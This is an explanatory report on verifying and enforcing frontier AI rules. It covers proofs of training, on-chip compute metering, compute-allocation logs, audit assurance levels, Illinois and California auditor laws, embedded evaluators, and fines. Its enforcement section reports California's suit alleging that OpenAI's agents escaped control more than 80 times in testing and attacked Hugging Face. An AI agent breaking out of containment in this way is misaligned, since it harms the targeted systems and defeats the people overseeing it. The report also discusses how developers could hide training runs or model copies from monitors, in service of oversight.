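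A proof of training lets a verifier check a whole run by repeating parts of it. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that it produces the saved weights. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 of them. If the records for 3% of the intervals are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Repeating the 100 intervals uses 1% of the original compute, or 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips 29 days.

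The verifier needs the model's weights and training data to check a declared training run, so one proposal is to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, would remove the need to share the weights and data, but they take far too much computation at this scale. The existing protocols for proofs of training also lack a mathematical guarantee that a dishonest developer cannot fool the verifier.

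On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip itself. Engineers have proposed three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which lets part of the chip work only while the owner has an allowance left. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and erases its secret keys if someone opens the enclosure.
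- The activity counters that chips already have, adapted for regulators.

The counters would be the cheapest option, but they are also the easiest to tamper with, because chip makers designed them to find faults. The small blocks are exposed across the whole chip, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 40,000 transistors are probably too few to include defences against physical attack. The enclosure is easier to protect, though nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. No working prototype of on-chip metering exists.

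### Why a treaty needs the least mature tools

Power metering and physical inspection, two of the tools that suit a treaty, can be deployed today. They can show that a data centre exists and roughly how busy it is, but not how much computation went into a particular model. Proofs of training and on-chip metering could show that, but both still require research.

The tools differ in readiness mainly because of who controls the evidence. A domestic regulator can question a company's staff, fine the company for lying and use records that a cloud company keeps for its own reasons. Under a treaty, the inspected government may control the cloud company, the grid operator and the courts, so the other side needs evidence that stays reliable even when an adversary owns the chips. Chip makers have had little commercial reason to build chips that provide it. Nvidia built the H100's security features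 to protect cloud customers from one another rather than to stop an owner from tampering with the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The paper instead proposes tamper-evident hardware, similar to the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material. This standard is more realistic, but it gives less protection against a state that compromises the design or the factory, because every chip in a production run would then carry the same hidden flaw.

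There is also little time to put on-chip mechanisms in place. Chip makers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and the paper suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. All of these dates are rough.

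Training spread across many sites could weaken cluster monitoring sooner. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet links. Training a model of the largest size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training, so for now it is a reason to keep improving the cluster map rather than to give up on it.

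Another approach would not have to wait for new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that copy the traffic of the inspected servers. A separate environment would recompute part of the work and release only a disclosure in a format that both sides have agreed. The two sides would not have to trust the same chip, because repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring would protect the system. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the two sides should test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how an investigation would escalate. Otherwise a technical fault could look like cheating, with serious consequences between rival states. The approach still covers only data centres that a state has declared.

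### Checking how models are run

As Ord argued, some of the computation that makes a model more capable takes place after training, so a complete check would also cover inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same four-level scale to 20 run-time mechanisms, 15 of which have commercial components in use. AI companies already count the tokens in each request, including those the model uses for hidden reasoning. They also identify account holders, limit how many requests a customer can send, and can suspend a deployment.

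Ansari warns that "deployable" here means only that the component exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, companies can log the region to which they routed a request, but the log does not prove which chip handled it. None of the main AI companies in the study lets customers use trusted hardware to verify which model produced an answer, although the infrastructure exists.

Ansari assesses the mechanisms against four kinds of adversary, each at three levels of capability: the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Many of the mechanisms work against an ordinary user when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because such a state controls the filters, the off-switch and the servers that produce the usage records.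 Run-time controls can therefore help a domestic regulator supervise a commercial service, but they do not fill the gap in treaty verification.

The ratings are fairly consistent but open to dispute. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed on five. The second person rated the other two one level more cautiously.

### A compute log for slowing AI research

The tools above mostly measure how much compute a developer uses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount of compute and how it is allocated as things governments could verify now or soon. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a detailed proposal for verifying allocation, so that companies could prove they have slowed the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses.

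First, each company logs every workload. If a researcher runs an experiment on 1,000 chips for 96 hours, the entry records 96,000 chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates, the person responsible, the code and the datasets, with links to any agents or further jobs that the experiment started. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the result in training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

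The company then converts all chip-hours to a common unit. If each chip in the example counts as 2.5 H100s, the experiment used 240,000 H100-hours. People and AI models sort the workloads by whether they advance capabilities. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. The company also estimates idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks not yet switched on.

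A log that includes idle compute can be checked for completeness. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million H100-hours in two weeks, and the logged workloads and idle time have to add up to that total. An auditor who knows from purchase and rental contracts how many chips the company has can notice if some of their time is missing from the log.

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company publishes a disclosure every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies it. The disclosure gives the share of compute for each use, the company's methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the framework that SB 53 requires,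 so that a false report has legal consequences, and later move them to financial reports or a dedicated law.

In their hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. The 66% appears to include 64% for the research itself and 2% for customer requests that feed back into training. With the slowdown, serving customers takes 51%.

If a company's total compute grows, a smaller share of it can still be a larger amount. After the total grows by a factor of 3.3, 20% of it equals 66% of the original total. Growth of that size would take about nine months at a fivefold annual rate, which is similar to the rate for frontier training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which would not rise as the company grew.

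### Could the error be as low as 6%?

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be at most 21.2%.

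Even with the larger error, an audit could verify a fall from 66% to 20%, but it could still miss a hidden training run for a frontier model. For the company with a million H100s, six percentage points is about 20 million H100-hours every two weeks. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the EU's threshold. Over eight weeks, the total would exceed the American threshold.

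Counting chip-hours is probably not the main source of error, because the total has to match the company's chips. Sampling projects need not be a large source either. If all 30 sampled projects are correctly classified, the 95% upper bound on misclassified work is about 10% of the compute in that category. If the category makes up a fifth of the company's compute, that is about 2% of the total. Further samples every two weeks would lower the bound.

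All of this assumes that a reviewer can tell what a project is for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) expects that distinguishing safety research from capabilities research will be "very difficult for a regulator". Companies know much more about their research than a regulator does, and most projects will probably mix the two. A reviewer who misjudges mixed projects will repeat the mistake when checking more of them.

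Dean and Larsen's broad definition partly solves this, because it counts a mixed project as capabilities research. But if most research is mixed, a 20% limit would also restrict much safety work. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use the remaining internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. This aim is sensible, but the dispute is about whether an auditor can enforce it.

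A slowdown also makes classification more important. In the illustration without a slowdown, other research takes only 4% of compute, so misclassifying all of it would cause an error of four percentage points. A company that had to cut its capabilities research might move much more compute into this category. If the category grew to 18% and a third of it really advanced capabilities, that third alone would use up the six points.

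Correctly classified safety research can also make models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that a company spending 25% of its compute on published safety research gains as much capability from it as from spending another 5% of its compute on capabilities research. This assumed gain is almost as large as the entire 6% error that Dean and Larsen would allow. Their figure is best treated as a target until auditors have tried the method on a real company's research.

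AI Futures Project would avoid most of the need to classify research as safety or capabilities by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced systems, since publication would reveal how those systems work. The group would therefore start by requiring about 5% of compute to go to safety research and raise this to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

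It would also require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve outside customers. Auditors could check this more easily than the purpose of a research project, because customers have their own bills and usage records. Auditors would still have to make sure that a company did not train on the material its customers generated, or buy training data that another company had produced with AI.

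## What independent auditors can check

Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures would depend on an auditor who can read a company's chip contracts and question its researchers. Outsiders rarely get that far. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and on products anyone can use. They distinguish three activities that people often run together:

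- Evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model, or of the organisation that runs it. A tester who sends a model 30,000 harmful requests and counts the failures is evaluating it.
- Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. A regulator who compares a declared 8 × 10^25 FLOP with a cloud company's records is verifying the figure.
- A frontier AI audit combines the two. An independent body checks the developer's safety claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

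An evaluation might show that a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 requests. Auditors need internal records and interviews to find out whether managers saw that result before they approved the release.

Even an evaluator with extensive access may not control what it publishes. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

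### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this visible. Suppose a developer claims that a classifier screens every biology request to its strongest model, including requests from its own staff. An audit of that claim might look like this at each level:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and it relies heavily on what the company supplies. The auditor could test the public product and read the company's description of the classifier, but would have to take its word about the versions that staff use.
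- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. The auditor could interview researchers and read the settings of internal versions, and might discover a team that works with the classifier switched off.
- AAL-3 takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The auditor might trace requests through the company's servers instead of accepting a list of where the model runs.
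- AAL-4 is continuous and thorough enough to rule out significant deception. The auditor would have to be able to detect a copy of the model that the company was deliberately hiding.

Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of compute, governance records and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, so it would not have to leave the building.

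Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so auditors can already do it. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 in the near term. An auditor who sees only a product will miss much of the risk at those companies, such as a dangerous model that only staff use or a safety team under pressure to sign off before a deadline. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Ruling out a hidden copy of a model is much like ruling out a hidden training run, and the tools for that are immature.

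Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from an auditing requirement. As evidence that outside scrutiny helps, the paper cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which found problems that developers fixed before release. But government bodies ran those tests, so the results are better evidence for outside testing than for private auditing.

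An audit's conclusions also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a new review follow each major release or serious incident.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier law requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it once a year. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The audit section sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

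The Illinois General Assembly's text limits the audit to compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, review it every year and issue transparency reports. It also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, which the audit does not have to cover. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant in a year when it concealed an incident, unless the concealment also broke the framework's own procedures. However, a federal law can substitute for the Illinois Act only if the audits it requires cover incident reporting.

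The auditor has to report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve its compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them

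The lead auditor signs the report. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" to write it, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for secrets such as security plans, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the model itself or require any tests of it.

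Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether a consulting firm has a financial interest if it owns no part of the developer but earns far more from other work for it than from the audit.

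Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. Separately from the audit, the developer must send the agency a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

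### A weak plan, faithfully followed

An audit of this kind can produce a reassuring report about a dangerous model. For example, two hypothetical developers, A and B, might both have frameworks that address requests for help with biological weapons.

Developer A promises to send each new model 50 harmful requests and to release the model if it refuses at least 40. The next model refuses 41, and A releases it. Developer B promises to send 30,000 such requests and to release the model only if it refuses them all. Under time pressure, B stops after 29,000 requests, all of which the model has refused, and releases it.

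A has kept its promise with a failure rate of 18%, while B has broken its promise even though its results imply a failure rate below about one in 9,700, if the trials were independent. The auditor would find that A complied and might have to report a material deviation by B, so someone who read only the two summaries would wrongly trust A over B.

The Act gives the auditor two further grounds for objecting to A. The auditor can object if A's framework doesn't describe how A incorporates recognised standards and best practice, as the Act requires. And if A told the public that its safeguards were highly effective, the auditor could report a misleading statement. But neither objection applies if A describes its test accurately and says how it considered the relevant standards. The Act calls for recommendations on compliance, and A already complies.

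There is a reasonable case for such a narrow audit, because it stops a private audit firm from setting public policy on how much risk is acceptable. A's framework is public, so anyone can see the 40-out-of-50 rule and criticise it, and the audit adds assurance that A follows it. B's framework is much better, but without an audit, B might not follow it. The case for a narrow audit is weaker if A has redacted the number or promised only "robust testing".

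Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits, in which auditors would judge a developer against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of validating the ones the company selected. They would also examine harms such as theft of user data or encouragement of self-harm, which fall outside the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit needs meaningful standards from outside the company.

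### California's two auditor laws

California enacted two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 creates an official designation, the "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
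| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody; the developer chooses | A state agency, if the auditor applies | Nobody, but the auditor must register from 2029 |
| Ties that the law restricts | A financial interest on either side; pay that depends on the result | Operational or management dependence; pay that depends on the result | Any interest or relationship likely to impair independence |
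| Who receives the audit report | The public and the state, redacted | Not specified | The audited company |

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing a designation. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency considers whether they have enough expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the bill's author, describes 2028 as the deadline for certifying organisations. The statute requires only that the rules be ready by then, so the first designations could come later.

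Legislators weakened the bill's main incentive for developers to get audited. In an early version, a developer sued over harm could escape liability if an approved organisation had certified its model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This protects injured people from carelessly issued certificates, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

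AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not check its own earlier work for the client. Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may work on the audit, and audit team members may not negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law does not, so an auditor can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends.

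Under AB 1405, auditors must state in their reports what they could not examine, including gaps in evidence or access. Illinois requires only a description of the methods and the information reviewed, so readers may have to guess what was missing. But California does not require the reports to be published, and registration is little proof of an auditor's quality. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures, but takes no examination. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead of those in AB 1405.

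### Evaluators inside the companies

Although these laws have not yet taken effect, two developers have voluntarily promised closer access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

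This went well beyond earlier practice, because an embedded evaluator would observe the people who make the decisions as well as evaluate the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test, but it might well pass the one in Illinois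 if a business partnership does not count as a financial interest. The two companies would have a much harder case to make under AB 1405, where the question would be whether the partnership could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's judgement.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives the terms. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except to user data, legal material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. That is a clear improvement on METR's agreement with OpenAI in June.

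Because architecture is excluded, METR may be unable to use the parameter method to check a training compute figure against a threshold. That method needs the number of active weights. METR could still use the hardware method if Anthropic shared its chip records.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Without candid interviews, an evaluator would learn much less, even with access to every document.

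On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that this first phase falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September with weaker terms than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. By late November, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge, and OpenAI had started a narrower programme that might expand.

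Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The most important difference is that a bank cannot remove its supervisor after an unwelcome finding, whereas a company that invited its evaluators can end the arrangement, though it would get some bad publicity.

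### Whether the profession exists yet

Critics of mandatory audits argue that nobody has agreed what auditors should check, that too few people can check it, and that auditors will be lenient with companies they depend on.

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was premature. She argued that without objective standards, a registry would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust". Her argument has some support in the science of evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that multi-agent systems add further sources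 of error.

This objection applies most strongly to audits that certify a model as safe. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the right model and before release, without deciding what the tests prove. Accountants already have general standards for such work. Auditors are therefore closest to ready for the kind of narrow audit used in Illinois, although it provides the least information about danger.

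Auditors are scarce, but the first mandate is small. CNBC describes a handful of small auditing groups, most of them nonprofits. If ten companies qualified as large frontier developers in Illinois and each audit needed six people, as many as METR has at Anthropic, the state would need 60 auditors. Supporters of a mandate reply that firms will train people once the law guarantees them clients, and that a law signed in July 2026 with audits from 2028 leaves almost 18 months to prepare. That is plausible for 60 people. Whether common standards will be ready is less certain, because California's criteria are due the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and California's registry may open as much as a year later.

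A small market makes the third problem worse. If four audit firms share eight developers equally, an auditor that loses one client over a harsh report loses half its income from this work. Neither Illinois nor California lets a company pay more for a favourable result, but a company that dislikes a report can hire another auditor the next year.

Nonprofits that refuse fees avoid some of this pressure, but they still need resources. METR used free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Personal ties matter too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR's published findings on the attack were unflattering to OpenAI, so such ties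 do not necessarily silence an evaluator, but the public cannot know what an evaluator with weaker ties would have added.

### How financial auditing dealt with the same problem

At the hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with audited accounts, without which, he said, "businesses would not work". The history of audited accounts offers evidence both for and against his argument.

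Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so disputing the accounts would have put more than the audit fee at risk. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as an official investigation approached.

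Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The Act gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and made the lead partner on each audit rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Board that supervises those auditors has its own source of funds.

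Brundage and colleagues want a similar division of labour for AI. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do most of the auditing themselves, but they consider a purely private system inadequate. Governments would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, approve or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They also call for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers. They urge work on other ways to pay for audits, such as having a regulator collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors.

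The comparison is limited because a frontier developer writes most of the rules that its auditor will apply. Andersen failed to apply detailed accounting rules independently, but its client, Enron, could not choose how those rules defined debt. An American-style oversight board could therefore make AI auditors more honest without making developer A's test any stricter.

California has given an agency some of the powers of such a board. The agency can investigate a registered auditor after someone reports a violation, and can remove the auditor from the registry, but AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. The audit section of the Illinois Act names no supervisor for auditors. Under the Act, a developer will choose its own auditor, and outsiders will have to judge the auditor's work from a report that the developer has redacted.

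## How regulators can enforce the rules

An auditor can report that a developer broke its own framework, but only a public authority can get the company fined or make it stop. The authority has to learn of the violation, prove it, and impose a consequence the company wants to avoid. In the EU, one body does most of this work for general-purpose models. Each of the three American states divides the work between an agency that collects reports and an Attorney General who can sue.

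| | Who enforces | Powers under the AI law | Largest fine | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand information, evaluate a model, order safeguards, restrict or recall a model, impose fines | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Without undue delay |
| California, since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services collects reports | Sue for penalties | $1 million per violation | 15 days |
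| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services registers developers and collects reports | Sue for penalties | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; the emergency management agency collects reports | Sue for penalties | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 72 hours |

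The Commission can fine a company by its own decision, which the company may then challenge in the EU's courts, whereas an American attorney general has to win in court first. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also step in earlier, by evaluating a model before release.

### What a fine costs a large developer

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. The $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois is 0.015%, or 79 minutes of sales. A fine at the EU's 3% rate is $600 million, or 11 days of sales.

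A company that is deciding whether to break a rule also considers the chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = fine × probability that the authority detects and proves the violation

If the chance of punishment is one in five, the expected penalty is $200,000 for a $1 million fine in California and $120 million for a $600 million fine in the EU. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model a week early. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. With a $600 million fine, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of punishment is above about 0.8%.

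These figures use the maximum fines, and actual fines may be much lower. California scales the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the Commission has to consider the violation's gravity and duration. The same fine takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the states' heavier duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, forty times the share for the larger developer.

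One argument for keeping fines low is that the state laws let developers write their own safety rules and punish them for breaking those rules, so a very large fine would push developers to promise less. That argument does not apply to hiding an incident or lying about a test, which deprives the state of information the laws depend on. A legislature could therefore keep fines modest for missing a self-imposed target and set much higher ones for false statements and unreported incidents.

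### Counting violations

The maximum fine applies to each violation, so how a court counts violations can matter more than the cap. A dispute over OpenAI's framework is an example. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published a framework in May 2026 in which it promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model is supposed to get a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

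If a court found three violations, one per release, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier as a violation, the maximum for all 12 would be $12 million, or 0.06% of $20 billion.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments its framework calls for, so OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. An earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex led to a similar exchange in February, described in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

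### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

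Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, calls a mistake. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

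The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. If 120,000 customers had each received a misleading assurance and the court counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $600 million, as much as the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California courts have previously counted individual misleading communications, in a case about pelvic implants in which they penalised Johnson & Johnson about $302 million.

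An order to withdraw a model can cost a developer more than any of these fines. If the model brings in half of the $20 billion, the developer loses about $27 million a day in sales, or more than $600 million in 22 days. An order to test models more securely would cost far less, but the company would have to keep complying with it, and disobeying it would be contempt of court.

A judge would have to work out what secure testing requires without a statute that defines it. In its complaint, the state objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments. This objection is weak on its own, because testers need to see what a model can do without its safeguards. The state has a better argument about containment, because more dangerous models need more reliable isolation during testing.

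In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. That may be relevant to what the industry can reasonably achieve, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. No court has yet ruled on either claim. IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 refers to cases OpenAI reported itself rather than confirmed cyberattacks.

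### The Commission's first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them, by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date may be when the requests were announced, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

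Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission therefore asked most of the known recipients about copyright and transparency, although the press linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents.

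Each Commission request for information must state its legal basis and purpose and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine models without relying on what providers tell it.

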